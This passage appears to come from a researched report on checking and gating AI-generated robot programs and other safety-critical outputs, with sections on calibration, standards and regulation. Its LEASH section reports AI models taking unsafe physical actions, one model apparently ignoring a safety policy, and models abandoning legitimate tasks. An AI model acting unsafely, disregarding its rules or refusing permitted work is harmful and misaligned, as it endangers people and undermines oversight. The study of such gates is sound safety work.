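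Suppose the gate admits 80% of the programs, the programmers would have got 5% of those wrong, and the checker is sound, so that η = 0. If γ is 0.02, the gain is

0.8 × (0.05 − 0 − 0.02) = 0.024.

In 1,000 jobs, the gate admits 800 programs. The programmers would have made 40 errors in those jobs, and the gated process makes 16, which leaves 24 more jobs done correctly. If γ is 0.07, the result is

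0.8 × (0.05 − 0 − 0.07) = −0.016.

The gated process now makes 56 errors instead of 40, so 16 fewer jobs are correct. Because the checker is sound, ω is also zero and the loss is exact. Improving the checker could not reverse this loss, because η cannot go below zero.

Even with a sound gate, γ depends on the generator, because some generators more often produce unsafe outputs that the rule fails to exclude. Human programmers might turn long parts slowly out of habit, so the missing clause about corners would rarely matter. An AI without that habit could often turn them fast. A rule that worked well for years with human programmers may therefore perform worse with an AI, and a change of model could shift γ again even if the gate stayed the same.

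Besides equal performance on rejected jobs, the comparison needs results that clearly either meet the requirement or fail it. The jobs must also come from a recurring population for the probabilities to have meaning. A site with hundreds of similar stacking jobs could estimate them by having programmers do a sample of the jobs by hand and auditing both versions.

One-off designs rarely satisfy these conditions. A new wing spar does not come from a stream of interchangeable spars, so there is no admission rate or old error rate to measure. Engineers rarely repeat the same design using the old process, and competent engineers may disagree about whether the result is adequate. Tan declines to use subjective probabilities instead. The formula also does not apply when the person who accepts or rejects AI drafts does the work after a rejection, because that person has already seen the AI's version.

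### When no exact check can decide

Some requirements are clear enough to test but take too long to test every time. Suppose the housings must stay stacked when someone bumps the table, which the site defines as surviving a push of fixed force from a test rig. Running a program in a fenced test cell and pushing the finished stack takes 20 minutes, so the site can't do it for every program. A simulation can give each program a stability score in seconds, but a high score does not guarantee that the stack will survive the push.

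Statistical admission uses such a score as a gate. Engineers run the physical test on a sample of programs, use the results to choose a threshold, and then admit only programs that score above it. Tan requires three targets: a maximum error rate among admitted candidates, α; a minimum share of candidates admitted, c; and a permitted chance, δ, that the calibration misses either of the other two. The guarantee is then

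P(η ≤ α and P(E) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability refers to the random choice of the calibration sample. Tan includes the minimum share c, known as coverage, because a gate that admits nothing would otherwise meet the error target.

The score may combine several signals, including assessments from different AI models, but agreement among models is weak evidence on its own. Tan cites Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Three models that approve the same unstable stack may all have made the same mistake, so the site still has to compare their agreement with physical tests.

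The required sample is easiest to calculate when engineers fix the threshold in advance and then find no errors. If the true error rate were α, the probability that k independent admitted cases would all be correct is (1 − α)^k. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

This is the earlier formula for clean audits, solved for k. It again gives 299 admitted cases for a bound of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. At 20 minutes per test, the first bound takes about 100 hours and the second about 1,000. If the gate admits 60% of programs, the site needs roughly 500 programs to get 299 admitted. Allowing one error raises the requirement for the 1% bound to 473 admitted cases. Engineers also need fresh cases if they used the first sample to choose the threshold. The coverage target needs its own confidence bound.

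Auditing admitted programs against the full requirement can put an upper bound on an exact gate's failure rate in the same way. If 59 randomly chosen admitted programs all meet the requirement, the audit supports a bound of 5%.

The best argument for statistical admission is that it can test the property that matters, while an exact check may test only a convenient substitute. Suppose an exact gate checks that each housing rests on at least half of the one below. It applies this rule without error, but 7% of the stacks it admits still fail the real requirement. Among the stacks admitted by a statistical gate based on the push test, 1% would fall in that test and another 2% fail the requirement for other reasons. If both gates admit 80% of programs and the old error rate on those programs is 5%, the exact gate produces a loss of 0.016 and the statistical gate a gain of at least 0.016. These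 numbers are illustrative, but they show why a site should not automatically prefer an exact check.

Still, an error rate of 1% may be far too high when one error could injure someone, and showing that the rate is much lower soon takes more tests than a single site can perform. The bound is also an average, so if 1% of all admitted jobs fail and every failure involves a heavy housing that accounts for 5% of those jobs, one in five stacks of that housing will fall. Tan has not yet tried a statistical gate in practice and says that testing one will require a recurring application.

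The guarantee also applies only to the model version and the kind of jobs in the calibration sample. A new model may produce stacks that score well in the simulation for reasons unrelated to stability. New housings, or programmers who start sending harder jobs to the AI, can have a similar effect. Tan therefore requires a fixed model version, monitoring for changes in the jobs, and recalibration after any material change. An owner using a commercial service may be unable to confirm the model version. The owner can keep testing a sample of admitted programs on the rig, but until the site knows the version and has calibrated the gate for it, Keller should continue to decide whether each stack is stable enough.

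## From a task description to robot motion

The gates described so far check a finished robot program. A request goes through several conversions before it becomes a program, and an AI can take part in most of them. The table shows the housing job at each stage of an illustrative version of the pipeline.

| Stage | What AI may do | Check | What stays fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request: a person asks for twelve housings in two rows | Nothing | The person may order work in this cell | The text, its author and its date |
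| 2. Structured task: object, number, source, destination, pattern | Fill in the fields | No field is empty, every name matches an object in the cell layout, and the stack fits on the table | The fields, once a person has confirmed them |
| 3. Plan: grasp, carry and place, twelve times | Propose the order | Each action is possible after the previous one; for instance, the gripper is empty before a grasp | The list of actions |
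| 4. Robot program: waypoints, speeds, gripper commands | Draft some or all of it | The file is complete, states its units and uses only permitted commands | The file and its hash |
| 5. Release checks | Add a hold | The speed gate and Keller's review | The verdicts, with the versions and settings behind them |
| 6. Loading onto the controller | Nothing | The hash matches, and the tool, payload and coordinate settings are the approved ones | The program and those settings |
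| 7. Execution | Trigger a stop | Speed, position and distance to people during the motion | The limits and a log of the run |

A misunderstanding is easiest to catch at the second stage. "Two rows" could mean two rows side by side or two layers. A person can see which meaning the AI used by reading five fields, but would struggle to find a misreading among several hundred coordinates.

Sources other than AI also cause variation in the later stages. Many conventional motion planners search at random and can return a different path for the same plan, so engineers need to freeze the computed path as well as the plan. Many controllers also round off the corners between waypoints to keep the arm moving smoothly, so the speed gate should check the path that the controller will follow. Some settings are not in the program file. If someone has entered the wrong gripper length in the controller,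 a program with a matching hash will still carry the housings at the wrong height.

Real designs differ most in what determines whether a program is released. A useful test of each is whether the same program could get a different verdict if a model judged the program or its surroundings differently.

### Planning a drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to NASA. JPL, the NASA laboratory that led the work, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude, a vision-capable AI, created the route without input from human route planners.

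The model produced waypoints, which *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) defines as fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. According to Caltech Alumni's *NASA's Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model had to identify hazards in orbital images and terrain data to place the waypoints.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can correct a wrong command before the rover acts on it. The engineers therefore checked the commands before sending them. Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary of NASA's announcement, reports that they ran the commands on a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry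 variables for compatibility. The two drives then covered 210 and 246 metres.

Such a check can show that the rover is able to carry out the commands. It would reveal a rock that the model had overlooked only if the simulated terrain included that rock. The model's terrain analysis could therefore still affect the release, unless the engineers examined the terrain separately.

A checked plan doesn't determine the exact motion either. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reproduces an orbital image of the second drive that shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. Two successful drives are also very little evidence of reliability, because by the earlier formula for clean audits, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

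### Compiling without a model

Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a compiler that makes no model calls. It compiles evaluations rather than motion programs, but the same division of work could suit a motion pipeline. The framework tests robots on repeated factory jobs in simulation, without resetting the scene between jobs. Each test needs an evaluation that defines when a job has started, finished or failed, and which figures to report.

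An AI agent first reads the task description and asks the person who wrote it about missing details. It may ask only questions whose answers would change the measurement or the pass criterion and cannot be found in the scene. In one task, a robot must lift a tote (a storage box) from a pallet and place it upright on a moving conveyor. The agent asks whether the job is complete when the tote is on the belt or only when it enters an X-ray inlet, and how far the tote may tilt. The person answers that the tote must enter the inlet and may tilt by up to 10 degrees.

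The agent then proposes an evaluation and labels each requirement as measurable from the simulator's physical state, visible only to a camera, or neither. A person confirms the whole proposal and must confirm it again after any change to the scene. The compiler builds executable checks from the confirmed proposal and allows only conditions on the simulator's state as success criteria. If nothing can measure a requirement, the compiler stops instead of substituting something easier to measure.

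Three automatic checks follow, one of which runs the evaluation while the robot does nothing. When the region where a job could start was too wide, this idle run recorded four completed jobs, which exposed the fault. But a wrong tilt limit can pass all three checks, because they test whether an evaluation works in its scene, not whether it matches the task.

Holiday Robotics measured this difference on the tote task. Four models each made three attempts under each condition, and the team tested the resulting evaluations against 15 recordings with known correct labels. When the models wrote evaluations directly, 6 of 12 passed the automatic checks. With feedback from those checks, all 12 passed, but the feedback corrected none of the 21 cases in which an evaluation had misjudged a recording. When the models asked questions first, the evaluations agreed with every label the team assessed, and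 10 of 12 passed the checks without feedback.

Asking questions therefore seems to help much more than repeated checking, though the study covered one task and changed several things at once. A simulated user with a fixed description of the task answered the questions and confirmed the proposals, so the study did not test how carefully a busy engineer would read them. This matters because a careless confirmation is the main way a model's mistake could get through this design.

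The same framework does rely on a model's judgement when building simulated scenes. AI agents build each scene, and after the fixed checks, a model acting as critic decides whether to accept it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as both planner and critic, 7 of 10 runs ended in an accepted scene. In a separate set of runs with Claude Opus 5.5 as the critic, only 3 did. The critics read catalogue descriptions instead of looking at the rendered scene, so they could miss that a teapot had been used in place of a vise-like fixture.

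### Fixed rules and a model's list of hazards

SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, decides whether a spoken or written command may enter the pipeline. Its gate is deterministic, but a language model supplies the gate's inputs. The model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's capabilities. It checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, first in the task, then in the surroundings and finally in the user's profile. For each hazard, it records the severity, whether the hazard is preventable and how certain the finding is. It also lists missing information.

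A second step matches each hazard to a template that people have written, containing conditions that would prevent the harm. The gate then applies the following rules in order, and the first one that fits decides:

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject |
| R1b | A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Ask the user |
| R2 | A hazard with no matching template | Hold until someone adds a template |
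| R3 | Critical information is missing | Ask the user |
| R3b | A critical hazard that the model marked as uncertain | Ask the user |
| R4 | None of the above | Authorize |

Suppose someone tells the robot in the cell to hand a housing to the technician. The model lists a cut from the sharp edge as a severe but preventable hazard, and a template exists for it. The model also lists whether the technician is wearing gloves as a critical unknown. R1, R1b and R2 do not apply, but R3 does, so the system prompts for this information. Once the technician confirms wearing gloves, R4 authorizes the command on the template's condition that the edge point away from the hand.

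Now suppose that the model's output omits the sharp edge and therefore the question of gloves. None of the first five rules is triggered, and R4 authorizes the command immediately. SafeGate then builds a safety contract from the matched templates, and both the plan check and the runtime monitor enforce that contract. Without the hazard, the contract has no condition about the edge, so neither checks for it.

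A wrong label can do similar damage. If the model rates an unpreventable hazard as moderate instead of high, R1 does not apply, and the command can reach R4.

So the release depends on the model even though the rules are fixed. İşcan's gate for sensor coordinates had the opposite default and released an answer only if the text supported it. This default is harder to apply to open-ended commands, where no text lists everything that could go wrong. But in the robot cell, engineers could record "sharp edge" in the parts list, so that the template applies to every housing whether or not that hazard appears in the model's output.

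On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones (92.8%). Two constraint-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorized 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o, used alone as a classifier, also blocked every unsafe command but authorized only 51.8% of the safe ones. The same model supplied SafeGate's hazard lists, so the structured analysis seems to have allowed more safe commands without allowing any unsafe ones.

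SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, where the correct response was to ask for more information. It did so in only 28.3% of cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. The SafeGate paper describes this as selective behaviour that needs further work. In simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 scenarios, but all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that rejects everything would have scored just as well. The paper reports its tests on a real robot only qualitatively.

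### Learned scores as the gate

In the third design, a model's score decides the release. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models that control a robot arm step by step and found that they can be dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Collision checking would not stop either movement, because the arm hits nothing.

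LEASH adds three gates to such a robot. The task gate reviews the instruction, the action gate reviews each proposed action, and the commit gate pauses a longer movement before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. Each permission covers only the task, action or operation under review. At every gate, a fast decision model looks at the current camera images and returns a safety score s between 0 and 1. The gate then applies

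allow if s > τ, reject otherwise,

with a threshold τ of 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate.

As with the model judge in AUTO, the comparison is fixed but a model produces the score. The threshold is lowest at the gate meant for irreversible operations. This may be reasonable if the model gives lower scores to that kind of question, but Zhu and colleagues do not link any threshold to a target error rate.

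The team tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and on 13 tasks with a physical arm. Human reviewers counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or probably would have done so without intervention. The table shows the share of harmful runs without and with LEASH.

| Model controlling the robot | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 15.4% → 0% |
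| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 38.5% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 15.4% → 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9% → 38.5% |

These are large reductions, and in simulation LEASH added only 1.7% to the average running time of the two models timed. But each model with no harmful runs on the physical robot was tested in just 13 runs, which is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. All four of these models also failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and placing a knife next to a person's hand. In some of those runs, the robot lifted its arm and then declined the task, or moved the knife far from the hand without finishing. In others, it never started moving. Such a robot would be safe but of little use in a cell where a technician often stands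 at the table.

The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the gates, because LEASH gives the model controlling the robot a written 13-rule safety policy that the baseline runs did not have. With the default decision model, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions in simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, guided by the policy, refused the rest.

The action gate looks more accurate, but as with any unsound checker, its results depend heavily on the model generating the actions. The team could label only the actions the gate approved, because rejected ones never ran. With GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol in control, at most two approved actions per gate were unsafe. With GPT-6 Luna, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got through the action gate, depending on the decision model.

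Retries also add to the risk. The policy forbids resubmitting a rejected action unchanged, but that rule is part of a prompt, and Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the policy in some runs. A fixed limit on attempts, enforced in code, would apply even if the model ignored the prompt.

### Protection while the robot moves

A fixed layer can also act after the release. It may stop the robot before it hurts someone, although it cannot correct a bad program.

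Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used a language model only during design. The model reads a standard for machine control systems and extracts the quantities for a safety rule, which engineers then have to verify. The resulting rule is

d(t) ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset,

where d(t) is the current distance between person and robot, v_max the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T_stop the delay between camera image and safety signal, and d_offset an allowance for braking, for example 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. If the person comes too close, fixed code stops the robot.

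Two identical computer boards run this code independently and monitor each other. Over 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes, the longest delay was 57.66 milliseconds, and the averages were between 35 and 40 milliseconds. If a cycle exceeds a set limit, the code orders an emergency stop, so the timing does not depend on the longest measured delay being the longest possible.

The delay does not include braking, so an engineer should check the rule's allowance for it. Suppose the robot moves at 1,000 millimetres per second and brakes in 0.4 seconds over 200 millimetres, while a person walks towards it at 1,600 millimetres per second. During the delay, the gap shrinks by about 150 millimetres (2,600 × 0.05766). The rule adds 300 for braking and so requires 450. But the person walks another 640 millimetres while the robot brakes, so the distance needed is about 990 (150 + 200 + 640). With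 these illustrative figures, fixed code that enforced the rule correctly would still stop the robot too late.

Huang and colleagues also introduced faults on purpose. The system detected a hung processor within about 2 milliseconds and a drop in power within 38 milliseconds. It took about two seconds to report a sensor fault because the team had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A failed board sometimes needed 40 seconds to restart, during which the other board worked alone. The design assumes that only one fault occurs at a time.

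The two boards protect against hardware failures, but probably not against errors in perception. A neural network finds the person in the camera image, so d(t) depends on a model's output. If both boards run the same network on similar images, they are likely to miss the same person, so the fixed code will not stop the robot. For this task, the team measured delays but not how often the network missed a person. It does not claim that the system is certified.

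*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does not use a learned detector. Its example is a small wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, whose ordinary navigation software estimates positions and plans paths with probabilistic methods. A separate safety function reads distances from a laser scanner and requests a stop if anything is within 5 centimetres. Another small program normally forwards speed commands from the navigation software to the motors, but replaces them with zero when it receives a stop request.

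The team used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program, to prove that the safety function satisfies

always (too close → eventually stopped).

The team also proved, on a model of the small forwarding program, that a stop request always overrides the navigation software. In simulation, the safety function intervened repeatedly, even after they adjusted the navigation settings to keep the robot away from obstacles. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time, including when people moved obstacles into its path.

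The written requirement was to stop immediately, but the team proved only that the stop comes eventually, because the model checker could not express time limits. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and even a stop after a collision would satisfy the formula. The proof also relies on the safety function's own record of a stop, not on a measurement of the wheels. The prototype shared its laser scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one failure could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that a stopped robot may still be unsafe if it is next to a hazard.

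### When nobody has written the rule

In Safe-ROS, a model's judgement cannot change the outcome of the safety function. The drawback is that the function responds to a wall and a person's foot in the same way, and cannot recognize that a phone is about to land in water.

The best argument for learned gates is that engineers can't write a rule for every situation in every home. The tests in *LEASH* include a cat that jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to drop in a dumbbell, and a user who mentions a pear allergy before asking for fruit. Engineers could write a rule for each of these after hearing about it. If the choice is between a learned gate that catches half of such hazards and a set of rules that catches none, the gate prevents more harm.

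Its errors, however, become errors in the release decision. When SafeGate's model misses a hazard or the decision model in LEASH scores an unsafe action at 0.6, the unsafe command or action goes ahead. There is no faulty clause to find and correct. Zhu and colleagues report that their gates return a score without reasons. They also concede that a wrong rejection usually only causes a delay, because the robot can try something else, whereas a wrong approval can cause harm.

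This difference suggests that where a fixed rule exists, a learned gate can serve as an additional condition under the one-way rule. In the robot cell, a model could hold a program because a housing seems likely to slip, but a program with a speed of 260 could not be approved, however high its score.

If there is no fixed rule to back up the one-way rule, the release depends on the model. Engineers should then treat the learned gate as statistical and calibrate it for a particular kind of job. Calibration is very difficult for a household robot that meets new situations every day. It is much easier for a factory cell, but there engineers also have a better chance of writing the fixed rule themselves.

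## What standards and regulators require

Standards and laws limit the robot cell owner's choice of which software may influence a safety-relevant decision. Some of these rules are much older than language models.

Tool qualification is one of the older requirements. To qualify a software tool, engineers collect evidence that it is reliable enough for a particular job. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program, and a faulty test program can miss an existing error. The amount of evidence needed depends on whether the tool could introduce errors or miss them, and on whether anyone checks its output.

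### Tools that write and tools that check

DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, requires qualification only if a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Its companion document DO-330 (2011) defines five levels of evidence, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on how dangerous a failure of the airborne software would be and on what the tool could do:

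| What the tool could do | Most critical software | Least critical software |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers also use its result to justify skipping some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other step skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has three similar classes of tools. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code directly or indirectly. Engineers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. If they can't get that evidence, they need effective measures against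 failures that the tool's faults could cause.

Neither standard governs the housing program directly, because DO-330 is for aviation and IEC 61508 covers the safety system, not ordinary motion programs. But their reasoning still applies. An AI that writes the program resembles a T3 tool, and no specification defines the right output for every request it might receive. That leaves the second option, checking what it writes. If engineers verify the AI's program as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for a handwritten one, the AI needs no qualification.

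Much of the burden then moves to the speed checker, because it is now the tool that could miss an error. As long as it only automates the speed check, it belongs in the last row of the table. If the owner cited its passing results as a reason to drop Keller's review of the simulation, it would move up a row and need more evidence. The AI's exemption also covers only the properties that somebody verifies. Nobody checked the speed of the housing's corner, so the owner would be relying on an unqualified T3 tool for that speed.

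An AI that only reviews work is easier to justify. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, describe an AI tool at NVIDIA that reads software requirements for the company's DriveOS system and reports possible defects, but cannot edit anything. They classify it under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which bases a tool's class on whether a malfunction could introduce or mask an error and how confident engineers can be of preventing or detecting that error. The tool could mask an error, but they claim high confidence of detection. That puts it in the lowest class, TCL1, which requires no qualification. They also rule out using the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate, and they tune it to raise too many alarms rather than too few.

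Di Miscio and Saracino's claim of high confidence depends partly on engineers and later development steps catching what the tool misses. Yet they justify the tool by pointing to tens of millions of possible document pairs to compare, far more than people could review, so no engineer will check most of them. This does no harm if engineers follow the one-way rule, but Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency after missed defects as a risk. They recommend introducing AI reviewers first and AI generators only later, behind deterministic checks.

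### Three uses of AI around a safety function

IEC 61508 dates from before modern machine learning and gives little help with it. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 tries to fill the gap, though as a technical report it informs engineers without binding them. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It distinguishes three uses:

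- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to stop the robot;
- a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI;
- AI as a tool for designing and developing a safety function.

The draft then sorts applications into usage levels according to how the AI can affect safety. The examples from the robot cell are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
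|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | A network stops the robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of that system, without automated decisions | A network looks for wear in the stop circuit |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI drafts the code of the protective stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI drafts the code of a diagnostic display |
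| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | An AI planner changes how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of sufficient separation | An AI writes shift reports on a separate computer |

The AI that drafts the housing program probably belongs to level C, because the program is not itself a safety function but affects how often the protective stop has to act. The quality of the AI's programs therefore matters even if the stop is entirely conventional. Suppose the stop fails once in 10,000 activations. If the AI's programs trigger it 50 times a year, the owner should expect 0.005 failed stops a year. If a new model's programs trigger it 50 times a day, it will activate 12,500 times over 250 working days, and the owner should expect 1.25 failed stops a year.

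A second scale in the draft classifies the AI technology itself. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For cases where they cannot show compliance with those standards directly, the draft includes a procedure for choosing the properties the AI needs and the methods for achieving them.

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will have three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026, but the draft can still change considerably. For Part 2, the *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body, widens the third use, designing and developing safety functions, to include verifying them. It would therefore cover AI reviewers as well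 as AI generators.

Annex C of Part 1 covers qualifying AI tools. Siddique considers it incomplete because it doesn't model the competence shadow, the effect of AI output on an engineer's thinking. Tool qualification addresses whether the tool works correctly, not when and how engineers use it, so Siddique wants engineers to qualify the whole workflow. This goal is sensible, though the size of the effect hasn't been measured yet.

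### Robots with learned safety functions

European Union law adds requirements for AI inside a safety function. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess many kinds of machine themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and such systems built into a machine.

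The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must not change its own settings while learning if the change could create a hazard.

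These rules would clearly cover a camera system in the robot cell that stops the robot near people and keeps learning on site. They would not cover a language model that only drafts housing programs, because it ensures no safety function. It is less clear whether they cover a network that the manufacturer trained before sale and then froze. Such a network can miss a person just as easily as one that is still learning, but the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network has stopped evolving and needs no independent assessment under this heading.

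### An explicit exclusion rule

Medicines regulators have proposed a much stricter rule. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

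For critical applications, the draft allows only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs produce identical outputs. A model that might answer identical inputs differently "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications by name. A language model with fixed settings and batch-invariant routines might produce identical outputs, but the wording would still exclude it. In non-critical work, manufacturers may use such models if qualified people take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

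A frozen neural network that inspects glass vials can meet both conditions and still accept a vial with a hairline crack.

The draft's other clauses require a subject expert to approve acceptance criteria before testing, and these must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The test data must be independent of the training data and cover rare cases. Manufacturers should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low, and they must monitor whether its inputs drift away from those it was tested on. This is close to statistical admission, so the draft relies on measured error rates as well as determinism, even for the models it allows.

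It also lets manufacturers test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but then they must monitor that person's performance like any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a review that failed. A client's AI tool classified the risk of production incidents, and the quality team approved each classification. Months later, a comparison by site showed that the tool had rated every incident at one packaging site as medium or low risk, although some should have been rated high. Its training data came from a sterile manufacturing site, and it looked for words such as "sterile" that packaging reports did not contain. The quality team had missed the error because each classification seemed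 plausible on its own.

### The objections and the current status

In its consultation comments, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association, objected to the exclusion (ISPE, 2025). It wants the annex to allow probabilistic, continuously learning and generative models in critical applications if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It also considers the division into critical and non-critical uses too crude, and points out that the draft does not define "direct impact".

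That last objection matters for separating the generator from the gate. Suppose a language model writes a production instruction, fixed checks test it and a named person approves it. It is unclear from the draft whether the model has a direct impact. It could be read as having none, because the checks and the person decide, or as having one, because its text goes into production.

The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the annex. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations again asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position. The agency expected to publish the final document by the end of the year (EMA, 2026).

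The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event, it was still considering the consultation results and wanted expert advice on guardrails, which are controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. It asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, how they could stay effective when the model changes, and whether any critical decisions would remain unsafe under every combination of guardrails and oversight. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics on the open first day. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

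The workshop suggests that the agency is willing to reconsider the exclusion, but it has not announced a decision. On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online reported that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that the inspectors' working group plans to give the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026.

### Exclusion or bounded use?

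The strongest case for exclusion is that inspectors can enforce it. They can ask what kind of model a manufacturer uses, check that its parameters are frozen and rerun some inputs. Under a rule that allows bounded use, they would have to judge whether each manufacturer's guardrails are good enough, often against rare errors that nobody would notice until a patient was harmed.

Drapeau favours a different approach, but gives four reasons why language models fit badly into the draft's other controls:

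- A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text and may not reflect how it reached the answer.
- A high probability for the next token does not mean that the statement is true.
- A provider can change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing.

Until somebody solves these problems, a regulator can reasonably refuse to let patients bear the risk. Relaxing an exclusion later would also be much easier than withdrawing permission from systems already in use.

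The strongest case for bounded use is that errors, not variability, harm patients. Suppose a frozen network misses 30 of every 1,000 cracked vials and a model that samples at random misses 5. The exclusion rule would allow only the frozen network. Variation can even be useful, because a disagreement between two runs is a reason to inspect the vial by hand.

Drapeau adds that medicines manufacturers already control variation in biological tests, and the even greater variation in people, by defining the job, measuring performance and making a named person responsible. Drapeau would apply the same method to AI by qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and requalifying them when any of these changes. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 also begins by defining the model's use, and sets out seven steps for assessing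 whether the model is credible for that purpose.

Bounded use is better in principle, because getting the same output every time is little evidence that the output is correct. But the 0.5% figure is useful only if the manufacturer has measured it on independent cases and the model has not changed since. A manufacturer using a commercial language model may be unable to establish either. Exclusion is therefore defensible for now, though for a different reason than the one the draft emphasizes. A better criterion would be whether the manufacturer can test the model independently and control its version. This would still exclude many hosted language models, but it would allow a probabilistic model that the manufacturer runs itself and has tested thoroughly.

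Neither rule removes the need for someone to take responsibility. According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### What software developers want to keep from AI

Many software teams have to draw these lines without a regulator. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, asked 860 developers at Microsoft in 2025 where they wanted AI in their work and where they did not, and derived 35 guidelines from the answers. In August and September 2026, they had another 258 developers rate the guidelines, 217 at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. Five of the guidelines prohibit something outright:

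| AI should not | Developers in this category | Relevant to my work | Want to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make or finalize security- and performance-critical development decisions | 226 | 91% | 84% |
| Make or finalize consequential design and planning decisions | 158 | 92% | 84% |
| Certify the correctness or quality of its own output | 128 | 91% | 83% |
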